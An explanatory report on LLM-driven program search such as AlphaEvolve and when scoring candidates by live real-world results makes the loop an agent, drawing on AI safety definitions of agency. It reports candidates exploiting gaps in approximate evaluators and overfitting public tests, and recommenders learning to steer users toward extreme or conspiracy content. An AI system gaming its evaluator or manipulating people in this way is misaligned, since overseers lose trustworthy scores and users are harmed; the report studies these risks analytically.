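# When program search scored by real-world results becomes an acting agent

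## How program search works and where its scores come from

Program search improves software by producing variants of a program, scoring each one, and making new variants from those that scored best. Researchers in genetic programming worked this way for decades, using handwritten rules to alter the code. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to alter it instead, and the method has spread from mathematics to chip design, logistics and data centre operations.

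Each variant is a candidate, and the evaluator is whatever gives a candidate its score. Most evaluators are calculations or tests that run inside a computer. An evaluator can also measure something outside the computer, such as the sales from a pricing program or the yield of a chemical process that a program controls. Scoring candidates then requires changing the world a little, so the process may be more than a search.

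### The loop, step by step

The modern form of program search began with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It searched for single functions of ten to twenty lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch drew millions of samples from its language model and needed a score within 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and can use tests that take hours. This makes slow and expensive tests practical, and tests that involve the physical world tend to be both.

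*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that shows how the parts of program search work together. The task is to join 50 points with as many links as possible without any three points forming a triangle or any four forming a closed loop.

1. A person writes a seed program that outputs some network, however poor, and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The same person writes the evaluator, which runs a candidate, counts the links in its network and subtracts a penalty for any triangles or four-point loops.
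2. The prompt sampler, a separate component, draws one program from a database as the parent and a few others as inspiration. It combines them with their scores and the user's background notes into a prompt.
3. A language model answers with edits, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, which yields a new candidate.
4. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns one or more numbers. Users can arrange the tests as a cascade, so that only candidates that do well on cheap checks go on to expensive ones.
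5. The database stores the candidate with its scores, and the next round draws its parent from the enlarged collection.

If every parent were the current top scorer, the search could soon get stuck among near-copies of one idea. To prevent this, AlphaEvolve's database combines two older techniques: MAP-elites, which keeps the best candidate of each of many types, and island models, in which separate populations develop side by side. When Novikov and colleagues fed the language model the same initial program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier candidates, results got worse on both problems they tried.

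Most candidates still contribute nothing to the winning program, though inside a test environment these failures use up only computing time. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems, each run 100 rounds long, and traced each winning program back to its starting program. The median line of descent had six steps on mathematical problems and four on programming-contest problems, and most of the remaining effort went into candidates outside that line. Industrial runs are larger. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

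### Scores as stand-ins

A language model in this loop can propose nonsense without doing much harm, because the evaluator filters it out. The quality of the results therefore depends heavily on the evaluator. It usually measures a proxy, something easier to measure than the result someone wants, and a search that tries thousands of candidates is good at finding ones that score well on the proxy without producing that result.

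Georgiev and colleagues found candidates that exploited flaws in the evaluator even in pure mathematics. Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never dropping below zero, but the evaluator could check it only approximately, at separate points, and some candidates exploited the gaps. Others exploited cheap language models that served as unreliable judges.

Pelleriti and colleagues measured a similar gap on programming contests, where a public test is used for scoring during the search and a private test is used for the real ranking. When they re-scored the programs that did best on the public tests using the private ones, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

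Georgiev and colleagues took, on average, at most a few hours to set up a problem. Making an evaluator reward the right thing can take much longer. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that guided the system to valid solutions.

### Evaluators by their contact with the world

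Evaluators also differ in how much a candidate can affect while it is being scored. Formal proof is at one end of this range. A proof checker such as Lean accepts an argument only if every step follows, regardless of what happens outside the checker. Georgiev and colleagues used Lean to confirm one of their results. AlphaEvolve found a construction, the AI system Deep Think wrote a proof about it, and another system, AlphaProof, turned that proof into a form that Lean could check. Unit tests are weaker than proof. They run a program on listed inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers, so a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that isn't listed.

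Novikov and colleagues used a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring performance, to find better ways of dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces. They timed each candidate on Google's own AI chips. They collected typical input sizes from users, searched on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The best candidate sped up the operation by 23% on average and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Although the timing was a physical measurement, a candidate could influence only how long a chip stayed busy.

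Searches for better networks, databases and schedulers mostly rely on simulators, which replace the real system with a model of it. According to Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Barbarians at the Gate*, this is because the real system's code is often too long for a language model to take in at once, and a simulated run can be orders of magnitude faster than a real one. Their case studies took a few hours each and cost no more than several tens of dollars. They concede that a simulator of a complex system is hard to make both cheap and faithful.

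Replay runs a candidate program on logged data. Real data are better than invented test cases, but they record how the world responded to whatever program was running at the time. A new pricing rule may look excellent on last year's orders, but the log cannot show which customers would have left because of it. Waiting for new data often takes too long. The Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve a 28-day demand forecast by more than 5% in about 200 rounds, which would have taken about 15 years if each round had waited 28 days for new data.

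A surrogate goes further and predicts the score itself, using a model fitted to past results. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve customers, describes a version for matters of taste. An expert repeatedly picks the better of two outputs, a statistical model learns to predict those choices, and the model then serves as the evaluator. A surrogate can be badly wrong about candidates unlike those in its data, and search tends to produce such candidates. The usual remedy is to test some of them for real and refit the model, which brings new real-world results into the loop.

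In a live trial, the candidate runs on real users, equipment or markets, and the evaluator measures what happens. YouTube has a system of this kind. The result is a real-world score, meaning one that comes from events outside the computer that the candidate helped to cause. Such a score can remove the modelling errors of a simulator or surrogate, but it may still be a proxy, as when a company counts clicks because it cannot measure satisfaction. Failures in a live trial also have real consequences. If Klarna had tested its 6,000 candidates this way, each test would have been an experiment on its customers.

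### The data-centre scheduler

AlphaEvolve's best-known industrial result is a useful reference case because it stops short of a live trial. Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign incoming jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if it has processor capacity left. Engineers call this leftover capacity stranded.

Novikov and colleagues searched for a better rule for ranking machines, starting from the rule then in production. Each candidate was a small function that took the processor capacity and memory a waiting job needed and the amounts a machine had free, and returned a priority for that machine. Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest priority, subject to some other objectives.

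For the scoring, the team ran candidates in a simulator of Google's data centres, loaded with historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. The evaluator thus combined simulation with replay, and the search needed no real jobs to score a candidate. The winning rule is short. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory, then

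priority = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The two fractions add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when *c* equals *m*. The rule therefore favours machines on which a job would use the same proportion of the free processor capacity and the free memory. Suppose a job would take half of each on machine A, but a tenth of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on machine B. A scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3, and B scores −(0.1 + 0.5 + 5 + 0.2) = −5.8, so the job goes to A. Placing it on B would have used half the free memory but left nine tenths of the free processor capacity, making that capacity more likely to be stranded.

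The team then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the production rule, and Google's engineers rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

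Two features of the rule limited what could go wrong. It only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor ranking wastes capacity but cannot send a job to an unfit machine. Engineers could also read it. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a scheduler trained by deep reinforcement learning partly because it performed better and partly because a few lines of code are easier to predict and debug than a neural network.

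The rule runs all day on one of the largest collections of computers in the world, but the search that produced it never acted on those computers. The 0.7% was measured after the search ended, to check a decision people had already made, and it did not affect any candidate's score. The simulator matched the fleet closely partly because Google can log what its jobs need and what its machines have free, and a job behaves much the same on any suitable machine. Shoppers and viewers respond to how a program treats them, so a simulator is a poorer substitute for them and a live trial is more tempting.

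### The customer's choice of evaluator

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes Google responsible for the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler, and the customer responsible for the evaluator, security and access controls. Software on the customer's side fetches candidate programs, runs them and sends back scores. AlphaEvolve never runs the evaluator itself, and Google Cloud tells customers to run it "wherever the objective can be measured". Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, ran candidates directly on its Frontier supercomputer.

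The guide recommends four kinds of measurement: direct calculation, performance tests on hardware, surrogates or simulations, and scoring on held-out data. It advises that the same candidate should always get the same score, that no person should take part in the scoring, and that an evaluation should take about ten minutes or less. A trial on shoppers fits this advice badly, since their behaviour varies from day to day and takes time to observe. But the advice is meant to make the search work well, not to forbid live trials. AlphaEvolve receives a number, which may be a count of links in a network or last week's revenue, and it can be attached to any of the evaluators described above.

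Customers also decide what happens to the winning program. Dmitrii Batkovich, director of engineering at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says its engineers keep control of the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. Other customers could hand more of the work to an AI coding assistant, which can use the add-ons in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* to configure an experiment, run it and help put the best result into the customer's code.

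### Returning an answer and acting

Google DeepMind has called AlphaEvolve an agent from the start because, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, the system involves interacting AI models. A different sense of the word matters for safety. A tool returns an answer for someone else to use, while an agent acts in the world and chooses its actions for their effects. Formal definitions differ on where the line falls, but on any plain reading the scheduler search was a tool.

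Suppose Google had replaced the simulator with the fleet. Each candidate would place real jobs for ten minutes, its score would be the capacity it recovered, and the search would build new candidates from those that recovered the most. The language model, the database and the method of choosing parents could stay the same. But every score would now require an intervention in running data centres, each candidate would start from the state in which an earlier one had left the machines, and engineers would approve the winner only after thousands of small deployments. One can describe this loop as the same tool with a more demanding test, or as an agent whose actions are the trials. To decide which description is right, we need to know what the loop selects for when its own trials affect the results, and how anyone could tell from the outside.

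## When an optimizer counts as an agent

Several writers on AI safety have tried to distinguish a search that returns an answer from a system that acts. Some look at how an optimizer works internally, and others look only at its behaviour. One group has turned the question into an experiment that engineers could in principle run. None of them discusses program search with live trials, so its status under each definition has to be inferred.

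### Selection and control

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things, selection and control. The standard example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that builds a possible solution, measures how good it is, tries another, and after many rounds outputs a single choice. A heat-seeking missile is the standard example of control. It has sensors and fins to steer with, but it makes only one flight, so it cannot try ten paths and keep the best.

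A selection process can build and test any option directly. An option's quality does not depend on which options the process tried before, and only the final output matters. A controller gets one course of events, and every step affects both the result and the remaining choices.

AlphaEvolve's search for a data-centre scheduling rule used a simulator and fits every part of the description of selection. Trials on the fleet itself would have introduced carry-over, in which one trial has a lasting effect that changes the scores of later trials. Any jobs that a bad candidate delayed would also have stayed delayed, whatever the search found later.

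Demski tested each of these differences as a possible definition and found exceptions. Quality of feedback fails because many search algorithms use noisy measurements, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Independence of the options fails because of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with fixed but unknown odds. No pull changes any machine, so the options are independent. It is still a control problem, because the gambler wins or loses real money on each pull and has to weigh learning about an unfamiliar machine against playing the best one so far.

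Many live trials resemble the bandit problem. A shop that tests pricing programs on separate groups of customers may have no carry-over between trials, but it still loses sales when customers see a bad price. A bandit algorithm accounts for these losses and moves customers away from weak options as evidence comes in. A program search that only ranks candidates and returns the best one ignores the losses, so the shop loses money on trials that the search counts as free. In Demski's terms, the shop has a control problem but is using a selection algorithm. Demski warns about a closely related mistake, noting that few people would train a neural network by gradient descent inside a website's live code, because performance can get much worse for a while before it improves.

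Demski's preferred definition was that selection is offline optimization, where only the end result counts, and control is online optimization, where each outcome counts as it arrives. Natural selection is plainly a selection process, but as an algorithm it looks online, because the organisms it "evaluates" live and die in the real world. A program search with live trials has the same form, so the definition also fails for the case this report considers.

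*Selection vs Control* also mentions searches whose objective depends on the choices made during the search, but Demski set them aside as an oddity of decision theory with little bearing on the subject. Searches with carry-over are normally of this kind.

The essay ends without a firm definition and suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. A chess program controls a game in which every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection, examining many and evaluating them separately. Selection can also contain control. A good search algorithm has to decide which option to test next, which is a control problem because every test uses resources and can't be undone. AlphaEvolve's prompt sampler makes a small decision of this kind whenever it picks a parent. On this reading, engineers should analyse a live loop both as selection, to judge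 the program it will return, and as control, to judge what thousands of trials will do to customers or machines along the way.

### Searching a map or searching the world

In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), John Wentworth instead distinguishes searches by whether the things they compare are in the world or in a representation of it. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock from a pile without exceeding a reference weight. They can use a balance scale to discard every rock heavier than the reference, then compare the remaining rocks to find the heaviest. This is a search in the territory. They can also weigh every rock first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers. This is a search in a map, and afterwards they must also go back to the pile and find the chosen rock.

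The algorithm is the same in both cases, but the trade-offs differ. A person can make the map before knowing what the task will be, arrange it conveniently and reuse it for other tasks. But the map can also introduce errors, for example if a scale drifts, a spreadsheet is corrupted or someone mixes up the rocks. The balance doesn't depend on an accurate map. For the same reason, many feedback controllers work well even when the engineers' model of the system is slightly wrong.

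A simulator is a map in this sense, while a live trial searches the territory. A simulator can go out of date, much as a scale can drift, and a winner can fail after rollout, like the rock that nobody could find again. But weighing a rock changes neither that rock nor the others, so the example leaves out the trouble with live trials, which is that they can change what they test. Google's researchers searched the territory when they timed matrix multiplications on real chips, yet their trials influenced almost nothing. A search in the territory comes closer to acting when its trials change things that people care about, or change the conditions for later trials.

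Some readers doubted that there was a distinction. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that the two rock searches use the same information and differ only in whether they store it in a separate system or in the pile itself, and that a map is a physical object too. Another pointed out that most optimization alternates between a model and the world, and that the resources each sample takes matter greatly. Both points are fair, and a search whose surrogate model engineers refit on real results is one such mixture. Still, where a trial happens determines who a bad one can harm, and a bad trial in a spreadsheet doesn't harm customers.

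### The causal definition

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal causal definition of agents. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its notion of "functional agency" on this idea.

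The paper's main illustration is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

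P(cheese | right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Choosing left gives 0.30, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter lowers *q* to 0.1, the two figures swap and the mouse should go left. Lowering *p* to 0.25 with *q* still at 0.9 has the same effect, since a mouse that usually slips should aim away from the cheese. Lowering both makes right the better choice again. In general, the advantage of going right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which is positive when *p* and *q* are both above or both below one half.

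Kenton and colleagues call *p* and *q* mechanisms because they determine how one variable depends on another. The mouse's decision rule is also a mechanism. A mechanism intervention changes one of these rules permanently, so the mouse can learn about the change over many rounds. Pushing the mouse left in a single round, after it has finished learning, is a different kind of intervention and gives it no chance to adapt. To test for agency, an experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and records whether the decision rule changes in response.

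Two further checks show why the mouse adapts. If the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the iciness of the floor, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops responding to the location of the cheese as well, which confirms that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about. The paper's algorithms use results like these to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They are proven correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that the changes reach them in a form they can respond to.

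Under the definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewired heater. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, in the same way. The training process is an agent, since training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the trained policy generally is not, because nobody updates it any more.

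Ryan Carey, who researches the same kind of causal diagrams, objected that this leaves a great deal to the person drawing the diagram. In a comment on Zachary Kenton's 2022 forum post about the paper, he argued that a physical system does not come with its policy labelled. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as part of a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight depends on anything that represents saving its queen. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the formalism relies on dividing up the variables, but thought that a repeated game supplies a natural way to do it. In his view, evolution would have given people other reflexes under other conditions, which makes a reflex the result of "an agentic decision by evolution". He also tentatively proposed a category of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from whatever made them, and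 which would probably include humans but not ants.

The paper accepts a version of Carey's point. Whether a variable is classified as a decision, a goal or chance depends on which other variables the modeller includes, so the test gives an answer only for a chosen description of the system.

### Two loops, tested

The causal test can distinguish two program searches that share all their code except the evaluator. For example, an online shop might use program search to improve its checkout page, with two candidates: a plain page and one with a countdown timer that urges the shopper to buy. The first search scores the pages with a fixed simulator of shoppers, and the second scores them by showing them to real shoppers. At present, 1,000 visitors make 40 purchases on the plain page and 50 on the page with the timer. The simulator predicts these figures correctly, so both searches return the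 page with the timer.

If shoppers grow suspicious of countdowns and the timer page yields only 30 purchases, the loop with live shoppers returns the plain page. The loop with the simulator still returns the timer page, because that page still yields 50 purchases in the simulator. Only the live loop has adapted to how its candidates influence shoppers, so only it is an agent in the causal sense with respect to shoppers. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss such loops, so this is an inference from the definition, but it follows their procedure closely.

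The sealed loop is still an agent in the sense that it adapts to its evaluator, as any working optimizer must. If an engineer edits the simulator so that the timer yields 30 purchases, the sealed loop returns the plain page too. By this standard, almost every program search is an agent, including one that looks for networks without triangles. It is more useful to ask which parts of the world a loop adapts in order to influence. For the sealed loop these are numbers inside a computer, and for the live loop they include what people buy.

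The same method can show which of its effects a loop adapts to. Suppose the timer also annoys some buyers so much that they do not return the following month. A loop that scores candidates on same-day sales will return the same page however large this loss is, provided earlier trials do not alter which visitors later ones receive. It affects loyalty without adapting to that effect. If the shop instead scores candidates on three months of sales, a large enough loss will change the winner, so the loop adapts to its influence on loyalty. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to distinguish incidental influence from directed influence. The distinction helps predict what a loop will do next, though an incidental effect can cost the shop just as much.

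Whether an optimizer counts as an agent also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the simulator's winner did badly in the real shop, engineers would notice and correct the simulator, so the search and its engineers together adapt to shoppers. Similarly, Google's scheduler search could not respond to the real fleet by itself, but the search and the people who checked its result on the fleet could do so together. People are slow to make such corrections and can decline to make them. An automatic link from results back to the evaluator removes both the delay and the chance to decline, and Everitt's phrase "proper agent" fits the resulting loop better than it fits a search sealed off from real results.

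### A user model fitted to past clicks

Replacing people with a model of them seems an obvious way to keep a loop from learning to influence them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analysed a content recommender built on this idea. Recommenders rewarded for actual clicks may nudge users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. The proposed design instead rewards the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The paper's diagram of this design has no path from the recommendation, through the user's changed opinions, to the reward, so the analysis found that the system had no incentive to change them.

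Kenton and colleagues showed that the conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. Engineers commonly fit such a model to records of past clicks, which include clicks by people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the records would differ, the fitted model would predict different clicks, and the system would learn to recommend different things. So the policy does adapt, through the data, to how people are influenced.

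Suppose viewers who see a few conspiracy videos go on to watch many more. A model fitted to their history may learn that such videos lead to many clicks, and a system that maximizes predicted clicks will then recommend them. If viewers had grown bored instead, the model would have learned the opposite. The system doesn't need to run experiments, because the log already records how viewers responded to past recommendations.

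The earlier authors probably had in mind a way of building the model that avoids this flaw, but their diagram looks the same either way. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose that such diagrams be trusted only if the agent's decision rule is the only mechanism in the system that depends on another. An evaluator fitted to people's reactions does not meet this condition.

The verdict on the shop also depends on when the simulator was finished. The simulator loop did not respond to the change in shoppers because the change came later. If shoppers had already distrusted countdowns when the shop collected its data, the simulator would have reflected that and the loop would have returned the plain page. "Fixed" therefore means fixed from a certain date. The search is at most a day behind customers if engineers refit the surrogate every night, but it misses every later change if they never refit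 it.

An older puzzle about reinforcement learning shows how easily an analysis can miss such a connection. In an actor-critic system, the critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. If the experimenter holds the critic fixed and changes what actions do in the world, the actor behaves the same way. The critic does respond, but only to make its predictions accurate, by maximizing −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the actual reward and *Y* the predicted one. Neither part alone seeks reward, although the whole system obviously does. Paul Christiano pointed out to the DeepMind researchers that one reasonable-looking diagram of the system leads to the false conclusion that it is not trying to influence its surroundings.

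Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser diagram with a single agent would describe the system correctly, but gave no general reason. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives one. It sets out when a simple model with one agent faithfully summarizes a detailed model with several parts. Roughly, any change to the parts must have the same results in the detailed model as the matching change has in the simple one. The paper also proves that the one-step actor-critic system meets this condition, and that the combined agent maximizes the reward itself.

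A program search with a surrogate is built much like an actor-critic system. The surrogate, like the critic, predicts real-world scores, and the search looks for programs with high predicted scores. An auditor who tested the search alone, with the surrogate held fixed, would find no response to changes in customers. Testing the two together over several rounds of refitting the surrogate would reveal the response. The parallel with actor-critic systems is an inference, and the proof does not cover program search, but the parallel is a good reason to include refitting in any test.

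Jørgensen and colleagues also proved a condition under which a system cannot be a non-trivial agent. A non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. They added this requirement because anything counts as a perfect maximizer of a quantity that never changes. If the mechanisms of all a system's parts never respond to anything, those parts cannot form a non-trivial agent, provided the simple model meets some technical conditions, such as keeping all the information about the agent's inputs. This plausibly rules out a winning program that nobody updates, but not a running search, even one with a frozen language model and evaluator, because the program the search currently rates best keeps changing in response to scores.

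### Two tests of behaviour

Two other definitions avoid asking what would happen if actions had different effects. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) looks at whole physical systems and does not assume that they contain an optimizer and a thing being optimized. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling into a valley qualifies weakly, while a growing tree qualifies strongly because it will regrow after someone cuts it down to the base of the trunk. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one changes where the rest end up.

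Flint's clearest computing example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still reach the right answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong one. A program search has some of this resilience. If an engineer deleted the ten best candidates from AlphaEvolve's database halfway through a run, the search would probably recover similar scores. Flint uses "retargetability" for how easily a tiny change can give a system a new target. Program search is also highly retargetable, since editing one line of the evaluator can change its target.

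By this standard both of the shop's loops are optimizing systems, but they contain different things. The sealed loop pushes a computer's memory towards a high simulated score. The live loop also pushes shoppers, and will push them back if their habits drift. Flint regards optimizing systems as a larger class than goal-directed agents, so either loop could be an optimizing system without being an agent. Kenton and colleagues found Flint's proposal insightful but thought it left open which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment.

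Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a test that needs only a record of behaviour. An observer tries to explain the record in two ways, as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an agent that pursues some goal more or less competently. Each explanation assigns the record a probability, with simpler rules and goals typically getting more weight in advance. If the observer starts out undecided, then

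P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d),

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the behaviour under all the agent explanations together, and *M*_d the same for devices. The test therefore favours whichever kind of explanation compresses the behaviour better.

The test was tried on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations were rules that chose each move from the previous move and what was directly ahead. The agent explanations were goals of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favoured the agent explanation when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, because a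 simple rule would have had trouble getting there. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, even though one could say that it "wants to avoid walls".

A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, is well on the agent side. It only turns a board position into a move, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of numbers. The description "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

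Kenton and colleagues see two weaknesses in the compression test. When a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, there is nothing to compress, so the mouse could not qualify as an agent. The test is also based only on what a system actually did, so something that suits a purpose by accident, like the rock in the pipe, may count as an agent.

### Where the definitions disagree

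The definitions disagree most clearly about the program left when a search ends. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a one-line formula, so a description of how it works is about as short as any goal one might ascribe to it, and the compression test would probably class it as a device. If Google had used a large neural network that placed jobs equally well, the same test would be more likely to class it as an agent. Under the causal definition, neither is an agent once engineers have frozen it, because neither would adapt if jobs began to behave differently. The table applies the five approaches to the shop's two loops and to a checkout program that the shop keeps unchanged after the search. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

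| Approach | Loop with a fixed simulator | Loop with live shoppers | Frozen winning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski | Selection | Selection among programs, and a control problem for the shop | Control, if it reacts to each shopper |
| Wentworth | Search in a map | Search in the territory | No search |
| Kenton and colleagues | Adapts to the simulator only | Adapts to shoppers | Agent only together with the search that made it |
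| Flint | Optimizing system inside a computer | Optimizing system that includes shoppers | Only if it steers sales back after a disturbance |
| Orseau and colleagues | Agent, if "raises the simulated score" is the shorter account | Agent, if "raises sales" is the shorter account | Device if its code is short, perhaps an agent if it is long |

This disagreement is partly about purpose. The compression test suits an observer who has to predict a system from the outside and cannot experiment on it. A frozen program can still pursue a goal competently, so anyone who operates in the same market has good reason to treat it as an agent. The causal definition suits an engineer who wants to know what a loop will learn to exploit, which is the more pressing question for a live loop. Of the five approaches, only the causal definition distinguishes a loop that adapts to same-day sales from one that adapts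 to loyalty.

Its weakness is that someone has to carry out the interventions. A shop can't change how its real customers react to countdown timers. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be most practical where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. A shop could run a copy of its loop on simulated customers, reverse one of their reactions and compare the winners. If the winner changes, the loop adapts to that reaction.

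If the winner stays the same, the shop has learned less, because the copy may have run for too few rounds or the invented customers may lack a habit that real ones have. The paper also describes a case that its algorithms get wrong, in which one agent can affect its payoff only because another agent adapts to its general policy. Real shoppers adapt this way when they learn that a site always cuts its prices on Fridays and wait until then to buy.

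## Scoring programs by live business results

YouTube runs a loop much like the version of the fictional checkout-page example that learns from live shoppers. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the program that ranks videos, train the altered program, test it on viewers and use the results to choose further changes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* and report several changes that YouTube has put into production.

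### One search inside another

The ranking program is a neural network that orders the videos offered to a viewer, and it learns from logs of earlier visits. Wang and colleagues divide the job of improving it into two optimization problems, one inside the other.

The inner problem is ordinary training. A configuration, Φ, covers what engineers normally choose by hand: the optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the network's weights), the architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and the reward (a number calculated from what a viewer did, such as how long they watched). Given Φ and the logged data *D*, training looks for the weights θ with the lowest loss *L*, which is roughly the error in predicting the reward:

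θ̂(Φ) = arg min over θ of *L*(*D*, θ, Φ).

The outer problem is to find the configuration whose trained network does best with real viewers:

Φ̂ = arg max over Φ of *M*(θ̂(Φ)), subject to *G*(Φ) ≤ *C*.

*M* stands for the "north star" metrics, the business results that YouTube ultimately wants to raise, and the condition on *G* limits quantities such as training cost. Wang and colleagues do not name the metrics. They treat the reward as a proxy for viewers' long-term satisfaction and warn that a network can get better at predicting a badly chosen reward while viewers become less satisfied.

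The outer problem is program search with a real-world score. Each candidate is an edit to the production configuration and receives its final score only after viewers have used the network trained with it. *Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a nearly identical pair of equations for a research system, but its *M* is accuracy on stored records of what people bought or rated, and a language model simulating users writes complaints. *EvoSkillRec* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also searches for recommender designs using offline benchmarks. So an auditor cannot tell from the equations alone whether a search affects anybody.

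### From proposal to live trial

At YouTube, live results are noisy and take days or weeks to arrive, so the system screens candidates on logged data first and splits the work between two language-model agents.

Every five minutes, the offline agent proposes candidates, starts training runs and collects scores. A typical proposal changes about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand. The agent uses three specialized prompts, or "personas", one each for the optimizer, the architecture and the reward. Wang and colleagues split the work this way because a single prompt covering the whole codebase led the model to make things up, which they noticed once the input reached about 400,000 tokens (word fragments).

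For the optimizer and the architecture, the score is the loss on logged data. The reward needs a different score, because changing the reward changes what the network has to predict. A network that predicts only clicks will have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction, since its task is easier, so a search for low loss would favor rewards that are easy to predict. The offline agent therefore scores rewards by measures such as how well the network's predictions correlate with viewers' long watches.

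The online agent runs once a day and takes the best candidates through five phases:

1. Selection: it ranks all candidates by how well it expects them to do with viewers, and picks the top *K*. Its prompt includes guardrails, such as a metric that must not rise by more than 1%.
2. Model training: it trains a network for each newly chosen candidate and checks that training has converged.
3. Live experimentation: it gives each new network a share of YouTube's traffic.
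4. Metric synthesis: it collects the live results and records them. Candidates that were already on trial and are still in the top *K* go straight to this phase.
5. Cleanup: it ends the trials of candidates that have dropped out of the top *K* and frees their computing resources.

Both agents read and add to an "Experiment Journal", which holds every configuration with its offline scores and any live results. Through the journal, viewers' reactions influence what the system proposes as well as which proposals win. The offline agent is prompted to lower the offline metric while raising the live ones, and it uses past live results to avoid kinds of change that looked good on logged data but failed with viewers. An auditor who saw only the offline agent working on stored logs could easily mistake it for a sealed search.

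Wang and colleagues tested how much this history helped on one offline task, which was to improve the optimizer. They averaged six runs of 70 ideas each and rescaled the losses so that lower is better. The agent scored −0.84 with the full history and 1.05 with none. Removing the history hurt performance at least as much as replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.85.

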